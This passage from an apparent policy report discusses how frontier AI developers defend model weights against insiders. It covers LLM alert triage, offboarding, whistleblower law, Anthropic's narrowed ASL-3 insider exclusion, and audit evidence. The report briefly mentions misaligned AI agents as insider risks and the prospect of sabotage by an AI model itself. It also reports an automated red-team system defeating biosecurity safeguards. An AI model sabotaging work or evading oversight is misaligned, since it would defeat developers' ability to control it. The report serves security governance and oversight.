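Language models can read the messages and documents around an alert, which older software mostly could not. In Canale's simulation, a language model removed 90 per cent of the false alarms it reviewed but dismissed 31 to 44 per cent of the real attacks. The complete system in the table avoided most of these mistakes by sending the highest-risk alerts straight to people and letting the model close only the others.

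Small tests on invented staff records show why accuracy alone is a poor guide. In *OrgForge-IT* (2026), two models had the same overall accuracy score, but one flagged three people and the other 41. In *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 caught all four planted insider entries but also flagged 39 of the 381 innocent ones, so about nine in ten of the entries it flagged were innocent. Newer models may well do better. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) reports that Microsoft's customers judged 80 per cent of 1,088 AI-generated security alerts correct. However, those alerts covered security threats in general, and the figure leaves out attacks that the system missed.

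The Information reported in February 2026 that OpenAI's security staff used a special version of ChatGPT to look for leakers. They gave it a published news article, and it searched internal documents, Slack messages and emails for the same information and for people who had access to it. Such a search can shorten a list of suspects, but access to a leaked fact is very weak evidence of leaking it, especially in a company that shares information widely.

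AI also helped investigators in the case of the recorder in OpenAI's conference room, according to Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company* and Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI's Hidden Recorder Case*. The accused engineer, who has pleaded not guilty, had allegedly asked internal tools about executives. Questions to a chatbot can reveal someone's intentions more clearly than a list of opened files, so a developer should log them and tell staff that it does.

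### AI agents under an employee's name

When an AI agent uses an employee's account, the log may show only the employee's name. An honest engineer could then be accused of something an agent did, and a thief could blame an agent for the theft. Agents also make anomaly detection harder because an agent can read thousands of files overnight as part of a normal task.

*ADR* (2026) describes a company's monitoring of its AI agents. Analysts found real problems in 34 per cent of the sessions they reviewed, most often exposed passwords or keys. Another 17 per cent were mainly the company's own security tests, and 49 per cent were false alarms.

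In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) note that most government rules on insiders refer to "a person", so they don't cover AI agents with authorised access. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Nadella (2026) argues that every meaningful action by a model should leave readable, tamper-proof evidence. To help investigate human insiders, developers should give each agent its own identity and record who started it, what they asked for and which actions they approved.

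### What an alert leads to

Most alerts should lead only to a short check. An analyst finds out whether the employee works with the team that owns the file, whether a current project explains the access and whether colleagues did the same. If the explanation is innocent, the analyst records it and closes the case without telling the employee's manager.

If it isn't, investigators should preserve the logs and search the employee's full history before they interview anyone. Google did not do this before it accepted Ding's signed assurance. As a precaution, investigators can suspend the employee's access to the weights while keeping them on full pay. Because an interview would warn the suspect, a lawyer should first decide whether to contact the FBI.

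Investigators are insiders too, with unusual power to read colleagues' messages. The developer should log their searches, have someone outside the security team audit those searches, and require a second person's approval before an investigator opens anyone's correspondence.

### Closing access when someone leaves

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that many insiders who stole intellectual property took some of it within 30 days of leaving. An employee who resigns should therefore lose access to weights and unreleased research the same day, even if they keep working on something else during their notice period. The security team should also check the employee's data transfers from the previous several months, because people usually decide to leave before they announce it.

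Timing is harder to get right in a dismissal. Revoking the employee's access several hours before the meeting can warn them, while waiting until the next morning leaves them a night for theft or sabotage. The safest time is during the meeting, with security staff present, as Jaros and colleagues recommend.

Turning off the main account isn't enough. The developer also has to deal with:

- badges, laptops and physical security keys
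- open sessions and access tokens, which may keep working after a password stops
- shared passwords and accounts at suppliers or partners
- AI agents and scheduled jobs that run under the person's name
- the right to approve colleagues' requests, and any part of a split cryptographic key

Someone should then try the old credentials to confirm that they fail. A single list of everyone's access makes this much quicker, particularly for contractors, because the personnel department may not hear that they have left.

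People still remember what they learned after they lose access. Ten of the 83 people in the study by Jaros and colleagues had deliberately memorised information, and others passed on things they happened to recall long after losing access. California voids most agreements not to work for a competitor, so a developer there relies largely on confidentiality agreements to protect its methods after a researcher leaves.

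### What colleagues notice and report

Searching for unusual downloads would have missed many of the thefts that Jaros and colleagues studied. Of the 37 people whose method they could establish, only ten used technology such as email or fax. Most of the others carried the material out, for example in a pocket or briefcase. Someone who saw them printing or packing was more likely to detect the theft than a computer was.

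RAND supports its advice to train staff to report suspicions by citing this study's finding that people noticed concerning behaviour before the arrest in 32 of 83 exfiltration cases (39 per cent) that ended in an employee's conviction. Somebody reported the behaviour in 23 of the 32 cases, and the researchers found no evidence of a report in the other nine. In 21 of the 83 cases, the employee had told someone other than an accomplice or handler what they were doing, most often a friend or a colleague.

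The researchers used only public sources, which may leave out things that colleagues noticed, and they studied only defence cases. The study also has no comparison group of honest employees, so the 39 per cent does not show how likely a suspicion is to be right.

The high share of reported cases may also mislead, because a report makes a conviction more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that colleagues notice 100 thieves and report 30. If courts convict 60 per cent of the reported thieves and 20 per cent of the others, the convicted group contains 18 reported and 14 unreported thieves. A study of convictions would find that colleagues had reported 56 per cent of the thieves, although they had reported only 30 per cent of those they noticed. This could help reconcile the study with DCSA (2021), a leaflet from the US defence counterintelligence agency, which says that in most cases co-workers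 admit noticing something suspicious but not reporting it.

Reports can also get lost inside an organisation. Dickerhoof, Zimmerman and colleagues (2019), in *Personnel Security Underreporting*, checked whether serious events in other US Department of Defense records also appeared in the department's personnel security system. Between 65 and 99 per cent were missing, depending on the kind of event and the matching method. More than nine in ten positive drug tests were missing. Somebody in the department already knew about each event, so the figures do not measure only colleagues' failure to report. A developer could avoid some of the problem by automatically sending the security team objective records, such as a failed attempt to open the model weights.

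Dickerhoof and colleagues summarise earlier research, which found that people keep quiet because they like the person concerned, doubt that the matter is serious, value loyalty to the group or dislike informing on others. Experts interviewed for PERSEREC (2019), a study by a US defence research centre, recommended clearer rules, training with realistic scenarios and better relations between supervisors and security managers. Some also wanted to hold people accountable for failing to report.

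Punishing staff who fail to report concerns could make things worse if they respond by reporting every foreign phone call. It would help more to give them a short list of things to report, such as a request to borrow a badge, an attempt to get round an approval or an undisclosed job elsewhere. The security team should also tell anyone who makes a report that it has looked into the matter, even if it can't reveal the result, because people who hear nothing may conclude that nobody read their report.

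A large number of reports is not necessarily a bad sign. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) found that American companies with more reports in their internal reporting systems later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller settlements. Well-run companies may attract more reports, so this does not prove that reporting prevented the lawsuits.

### Does surveillance reduce misconduct?

Monitoring that focuses on theft can deter it. Lamar Pierce, Daniel Snow and Andrew McAfee (2015) studied 392 American restaurants that introduced software to detect staff theft. Recorded theft fell by about a fifth and sales rose. Most of the change seemed to come from existing employees behaving differently, although some employees may have found ways to steal that the software missed.

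Monitoring can increase the misconduct it is meant to prevent. In an experiment by Chase Thiel and colleagues (2023) with about 200 American workers, those who knew the researchers were monitoring them were more likely to cheat on a task. Monitoring seemed to make people feel less responsible for their own conduct, and the effect was weaker when they thought their employer treated them fairly.

Across 70 samples, Rudolf Siegel, Cornelius König and Veronika Lazar (2022) found that electronic monitoring was associated with slightly more stress (r = 0.11) and slightly more misconduct (r = 0.09), and had practically no relationship with performance. The link with misconduct might arise partly because employers monitor employees more closely where misconduct is already common.

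None of these studies involved espionage or model weights, but they give a developer some reason to monitor protected files closely and not to track keystrokes or breaks. RAND recommends telling employees that the company monitors their interactions with the weights, to deter theft. At SL4, it also recommends some monitoring systems that most employees cannot see. A developer can do both by telling employees that hidden systems exist and what they protect, but not how they work.

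### Leak investigations and safety warnings

Monitoring software can mistake a researcher preparing a safety warning for a thief, because both might read other teams' test results, save copies and contact somebody outside the company. Investigators who start from a news article will find an employee who told a reporter about a dangerous failure as easily as one who revealed a training method.

OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had shared a planning document about safety and security with three outside researchers, after checking it for sensitive material. He also said that he had earlier sent board members a memo about weak security, which annoyed managers, and that the company told him the memo was part of the reason for his dismissal. OpenAI denied that raising these concerns had led to his departure. Whichever account is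 right, colleagues with similar worries saw a critic of the company's security lose his job in a leak investigation.

The following month, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported on the agreements that OpenAI gave to departing employees. The agreements barred them from ever criticising the company and from revealing that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign risked losing vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left over safety concerns, refused to sign and expected to give up most of his family's wealth.

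OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. The company said it would not cancel vested equity, and released former employees from the ban on criticism unless it bound both sides. In July, whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission to investigate whether other OpenAI agreements illegally discouraged staff from contacting regulators. OpenAI said its policy protected their right to do so.

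Silencing critics also harms security, because a company that discourages warnings may leave weaknesses open for an insider to exploit. OpenAI staff raised concerns internally about the company's security practices, according to AsiaOne. A developer can reasonably forbid departing staff to reveal model designs or training methods, but it should not forbid criticism. Its agreements should state plainly that employees may report concerns to the authorities.

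### Whistleblower law in California and the EU

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued in a June 2024 open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they cover illegal conduct, while many of the risks of AI were not yet regulated. California addressed part of this complaint with SB 53, a frontier AI law signed in September 2025. The EU relies on its general whistleblower directive, which now covers breaches of its AI Act.

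| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive and AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | August 2026 for breaches of the AI Act |
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff, among others |
| What they may report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law | Breaches of the AI Act and of other listed EU laws |
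| Where they may report | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with power over them or power to investigate | The employer or a public authority, and the public in limited circumstances |
| Internal channel | Large frontier developers must accept anonymous reports and send monthly updates | Employers with at least 50 workers must usually acknowledge a report within seven days and respond within about three months |

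SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An engineer outside the safety teams may have to rely on California's older law, which protects employees in general when they report suspected violations of law. Someone who reports a reckless but legal practice might not be protected by either law.

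US federal trade secret law also protects a person who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. It does not protect someone who gives the secret to a journalist, and none of these laws would excuse an employee who copied the weights for a competitor and later claimed to be a whistleblower. Investigators should treat the report and the theft separately, because an employee who stole the weights may still have raised a valid concern.

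### When the suspect is a senior official

An ordinary reporting channel fails if it leads to the person under suspicion. SB 53 requires large developers to share reports with their officers and directors every quarter, but they need not share a report with an officer or director accused in it. RAND suggests going to the FBI in such cases, which avoids the company's own channels. At SL4, RAND also recommends vetting investors, who could press executives to weaken security.

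A developer could send every report to two recipients, such as an outside law firm and the chair of a board committee. Anyone named in a report would automatically lose access to it. If the report named the chair, the law firm would contact another independent director. When a report accuses an executive, the investigators should answer to the same committee for that case, and the executive should have no power over their pay or the logs they need. If the suspect controls the board, an outside authority may be the only safe recipient.

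If only three people knew the facts in an anonymous report, others may be able to work out who wrote it. The developer should host the reporting form outside its own network, exclude visits to it from staff monitoring, and forbid the security team from trying to identify the author. If the committee knows who the author is, it can check their pay, duties and performance reviews for a year afterwards, since retaliation may begin long after the investigation closes.

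## Judging whether a developer has done enough

A board member, customer or regulator who wants to judge a developer's defences against insiders usually has to start with its public promises. These are useful only if they make clear which insiders the developer is trying to stop, and most do not.

### What five developers promise

AI companies use frontier safety policies to explain how they will manage severe risks from their most capable models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of these policies and found measures to secure model weights in eleven. The table covers Anthropic's policy as of December 2026 and the versions of the other four policies that METR listed a year earlier.

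| Developer | Promise about securing models | Insiders covered |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | To maintain or improve the protections it introduced in May 2025 | Staff without access to the systems that process weights |
| OpenAI | To have "appropriate security controls" while developing a model with dangerous capabilities | The main rule names none |
| Google DeepMind | To match RAND's SL2, SL3 or SL4, roughly, depending on what the model can do | None at SL2; insiders from SL3 |
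| Meta | To restrict a high-risk model to a core research team, and a critical-risk model to a few experts | People outside the approved group |
| xAI | To stop a motivated attacker who is not a state from stealing critical model information | Not stated |

Google DeepMind gives the clearest answer because it uses RAND's security levels. It assigns SL2 to models that could help someone make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, but RAND did not design SL2 to stop insiders. It assigns SL3, which covers insiders, to models that greatly speed up AI research. An employee could therefore face weaker controls on a model useful to terrorists than on one useful to rival developers.

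Read literally, xAI's promise covers an engineer who steals for a start-up but not one who steals for a foreign government. Meta limits how many people could take a model but doesn't promise to stop those who still have access. OpenAI suggests controls such as restricting access and commissioning independent security audits, but it decides what is appropriate for an engineer who already has access.

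Developers also revise these documents often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had five versions between February and July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed the July version as the latest on 2 December. The other four companies may have replaced the texts in the table. An assessor should keep a dated copy of each policy and compare it with the next version.

### How Anthropic narrowed its promise

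On 14 May 2025, eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic widened the exclusion for insiders in ASL-3, its security standard for such models. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all insiders working for a state and all "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision in its log of changes.

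"Sophisticated" here describes an insider's access, not their skill. The standard therefore covers a highly skilled hacker in the sales department, who counts as a "basic" insider, but not a careless engineer who counts as sophisticated because they can request access to the systems that process weights.

Anthropic gave two reasons for the change. First, at this level of capability, it was mainly worried that many people might get help with weapons from a model without safeguards. It thought they were more likely to get that help by jailbreaking the model than by stealing it, and that few employees could steal it anyway. Second, for models that could do the work of a junior AI researcher, it saw the main danger as sabotage by the AI itself, which does not require anyone to steal the weights.

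The first reason is fairly strong if the thief keeps the model for private use, because amateurs would never get hold of it, but weaker if the thief publishes or sells the copy. Critics also rejected the second reason, because a model that can automate research would be valuable to a less careful developer.

Another objection was about hackers who take over employees' accounts. Criminal groups often break in this way, and Anthropic still aimed to stop them. If the employee can request access to the weights, the hacker poses much the same problem as a dishonest engineer, except that Anthropic requires a physical security key that a remote hacker would not have. Even so, a company that has stopped trying to defend against its own engineers will find it harder to show that it can defend against someone using their accounts.

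Critics suspected from the timing that Anthropic could not meet the old standard when it released Opus 4. Anthropic did not give this as a reason for the change, and its public documents do not show whether the critics were right.

Six months later, a dispute arose over whether an insider has to work for Anthropic. Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, pointed out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Claude in their own data centres. An executive at one of these companies could order a team to take the weights from a machine the company physically controls. Anthropic had listed corporate espionage teams among the attackers it aimed to stop.

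Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections in cloud data centres too. His colleague Holden Karnofsky said the May change had put this threat out of scope, because he counted people with authorised access at partner companies as insiders. Habryka thought this made the excluded group 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas the readers he had consulted expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights.

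Karnofsky's definition is normal in security, and it fits the LLaMA and Mistral leaks, in which the insiders worked elsewhere. But a promise is too vague to assess if informed readers cannot tell whether it excludes 50 people or 3,000. Karnofsky said he would press for the next version to clarify or revise the wording.

### What Anthropic promises today

In the next version, issued in February 2026, Anthropic dropped the detailed definitions and separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The research organisation GovAI explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic now thinks some of its old commitments make sense only if other companies match them, since it might otherwise fall behind.

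The industry recommendations are much stricter about insiders. They apply once AI could replace a developer's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or once automated research has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. At that point, Anthropic thinks a developer should be able to argue convincingly that even malicious employees with the most access would gain little ability to cause a catastrophe. The developer would probably have to restrict or monitor everyone, "up to and including the company’s CEO", and protect against theft at about RAND's SL4.

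Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations on its own. It has promised to delay development if necessary when it is clearly ahead of its competitors, or when all the competitors with similar models already have strong protections. Neither condition would be met in an ordinary close race.

In a safety roadmap updated on 19 October, Anthropic (2026) sets a target of 1 January 2027 for keeping central records of all critical development work and using AI to search them for concerning behaviour by employees and AI systems. Its target for a wider effort to harden its systems against theft is 1 July 2027. It calls these dates public goals rather than hard commitments. The company also considers it plausible that AI could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, so the danger from such AI could arrive months before the hardening is complete.

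The roadmap also shows how priorities compete. In May, Anthropic postponed part of its research into extreme security so that the same staff could work on more immediate improvements. It was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how far isolation would slow its work, but had given less attention to the corresponding physical security. It planned to move some systems that run finished models into isolated environments soon.

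The exclusion of people with access to the weights now appears only in the policy's changelog. Since Anthropic plans to maintain or improve protections that were never meant to stop those people, an assessor should assume the gap remains until the company shows otherwise.

### European, Californian and White House rules

The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. A developer that signs the code has to state which attackers it aims to stop, and insiders must be among them. The code's measures include:

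- background checks on employees and contractors who could read or change unpublished weights
- training in how to recognise and report insider threats
- a register of every device and location that stores the weights
- limits on output and on how many people have unrestricted access.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta declined. The code sets no maximum for how many people can access model weights or how many gigabytes can be transferred, so two developers could both follow it and have very different levels of protection. It requires them to tell the EU's AI Office about a serious security breach, including the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it.

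California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights against unauthorised changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company. They must follow what they publish and may not make materially false statements about their management of catastrophic risk. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation. But the law sets no minimum standard, so an honest developer with weak controls could comply.

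SB 53's duty to report incidents is also narrow, covering stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury. A developer that discovered a theft that had injured no one might have to report it to EU regulators within days, but not to California regulators.

On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they agreed to four layers of control for frontier models. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks the monitoring, an independent outsider assesses it, and an independent board committee receives all their reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

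*Trump Signs ‘Super Intelligence’ Executive Order, Industry Accord* (Mascellino and Edwards, 2026) mentions no provision on stolen weights or human insiders. The controls it describes deal with dangerous capabilities and with models that hack other systems. A company could still have its auditor and board committee check insider controls too, which would cost less than setting up a separate arrangement.

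The accord creates no legal duties. President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

### Who checks, and what they can see

The same promise is worth more if somebody independent can test it. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), examined seven American systems for enforcing security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, then sketched several ways to do the same for AI developers. The table draws on the study to compare four kinds of check.

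| Check | What the checker can see | Main weakness | What happens after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Whatever the company decides to disclose | Nobody tests the claims | Bad publicity, or a penalty if a law forbids false statements |
| Hired auditor | Records, systems and staff within an agreed scope | The company pays and can leave awkward subjects out | The company receives a critical report, which it may not publish |
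| Industry certification | A self-assessment and an outside audit against a shared standard | Companies have little incentive to join, so the standard may be lenient to attract them | Suspension or loss of the certificate, and public disclosure of the failure |
| Government inspection | Sites, records, incident reports and the government's own attempts to break in | It needs a new law and skilled inspectors | Penalties or an order to suspend operations |

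Mitch and colleagues expected government enforcement to provide the most security and burden companies the most. They rated industry certification medium to low for security, and self-regulation low. They also proposed an intermediate option, in which an outside assessor checks any developer that wants to sell to the federal government. A developer that failed could not make those sales, but one that did not want federal customers could ignore the scheme. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, since nobody has yet run such a system for AI developers.

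The four checks can also support each other. A government inspector can start from an auditor's findings, and both can test the specific claims in a developer's self-report. Whistleblowers can tell inspectors and auditors where to look.

An audit is much more useful if it tests how a control works in practice, not just how it is designed. Reading the rule that two people must approve each copy of the weights shows only that the rule exists. To find out whether staff follow it, the auditor has to examine actual approvals. Suppose that 2 per cent of a large number of approvals were improper, for instance because the requester approved their own request through a second account. An auditor who examined 25 at random would have only a 40 per cent chance of finding at least one improper approval (1 − 0.98²⁵). With 150, the chance would be 95 per cent. The auditor should choose the sample, because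 a company that chose it could leave out improper approvals without saying anything false.

Like an outside red team, inspectors and auditors become insiders themselves, but this is a poor reason to refuse inspection.

### Five pieces of evidence to request

An assessor with limited time should ask for numbers and the records behind them. The table's comparisons come from RAND's SL3 examples where those include a figure. The other comparisons are suggestions.

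| Evidence | Number to request | Record behind it | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| People able to copy weights | The total on a stated date, including executives, contractors and partners' staff | Permissions exported from every system that holds a copy | At most 20 |
| Total output cap | Gigabytes a year for all users together | The settings that enforce the cap, and last year's actual output | Less than 1 per cent of the model's size a year |
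| Last credentialed test | Its date, the roles the team imitated and the routes it found | The red team's own report and the results of retests | Within the past year, with every route closed and retested |
| Time to detection | The median, the longest time and the number of actions nobody noticed | The red team's log beside the security team's | Well under the time needed to copy a tenth of the model |
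| Reviews of sensitive staff | The share of people reviewed on time | Each person's due date and completion date | Everyone, or suspended access for those overdue |

The cap and the time taken to notice a theft need to be judged together. If a thief takes data at the full cap of *C* gigabytes a year and the developer notices after *T* days, about *CT*/365 gigabytes will have left. For a 1 TB model, a cautious developer would treat 100 GB as enough to be useful to a thief. With a cap of 10 GB a year, a 30-day delay would let out 0.8 GB, less than 1 per cent of that amount. With a cap of 600 GB a year, the same delay would let out 49 GB, or nearly half.

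That calculation does not apply to people who can copy the weights directly, since the cap does not slow them down, so the assessor needs a separate count of them. A developer may reasonably have 25 such people rather than 20 if each copy requires a second person's approval, but it should be able to explain what the extra five do.

Percentages can hide the most important exceptions. If a developer reviewed 95 per cent of its 200 staff in sensitive roles on time, ten are overdue. The assessor should ask whether any of the ten can copy model weights, and whether any are executives whom the security team was reluctant to chase.

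A developer concerned that publishing exact figures would help attackers could instead publish an upper limit, such as "no more than 20 people can copy the weights", which an auditor could confirm against the confidential list. The concern is fair for names, settings and open weaknesses, but much less convincing for an upper limit. If the developer does not know how many people can copy the weights, the assessor should report that as a failure, because a company that cannot count these people cannot be enforcing a limit on them.

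### Anthropic's documents against the list

Anthropic publishes a detailed policy, a roadmap and regular risk reports, so these documents are a fair test of what an outsider can learn. The policy and roadmap don't give a number for any of the five requests.

**People able to copy weights.** Anthropic has described temporary permissions and approval by a second person, but neither document gives the number of people who can use them. The estimates in the dispute with Habryka do not help much because they cover people with access to systems that process weights, many of whom may be unable to copy the weights.

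Anthropic's policy and roadmap still give no figure for the limits on total outgoing data that the company described in 2025, so readers cannot tell how far it has tightened them.

**Last credentialed test.** In October 2024, Anthropic published non-binding plans for outside red teams to simulate attacks by insiders. The two current documents do not give the date or result of any such test. The roadmap does give detailed results for a different test, in which an automated system tried to get past safeguards against biological weapons and matched or beat the best human attempt in all 24 comparisons. Anthropic could presumably publish a similar summary of an insider test without revealing the routes the team used.

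Neither document gives a **time to detection**. The planned central records should make it easier to measure, and an assessor could ask for the first results soon after the January target.

**Reviews of sensitive staff.** Neither document reports how many people in sensitive posts the company reviews, or how often.

An assessor could conclude from these documents that Anthropic has chosen several sensible controls and has not unconditionally promised to stop the people with the most access. Without the missing numbers, an outsider cannot conclude that the company has done enough. Their absence is not evidence that the controls are weak, since a company could have excellent figures and keep them private.

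The next place to look is the "Model weight security" section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). The company also gives an unredacted version of each risk report to at least 200 employees. Until July 2026, its policy was to give that version to all staff with ordinary clearance. The smaller audience reduces the risk of a leak but leaves fewer people able to notice a false statement.

Anthropic requires an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the risk. The trust that helps oversee the company can also request a review. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they receive almost everything. But the policy asks them to have expertise in testing models for dangerous capabilities, which is different from knowing how an engineer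 might steal a model. Anthropic can divide a report among several reviewers, so it could give the section on weight security and the five records to someone who has run an insider-risk programme.
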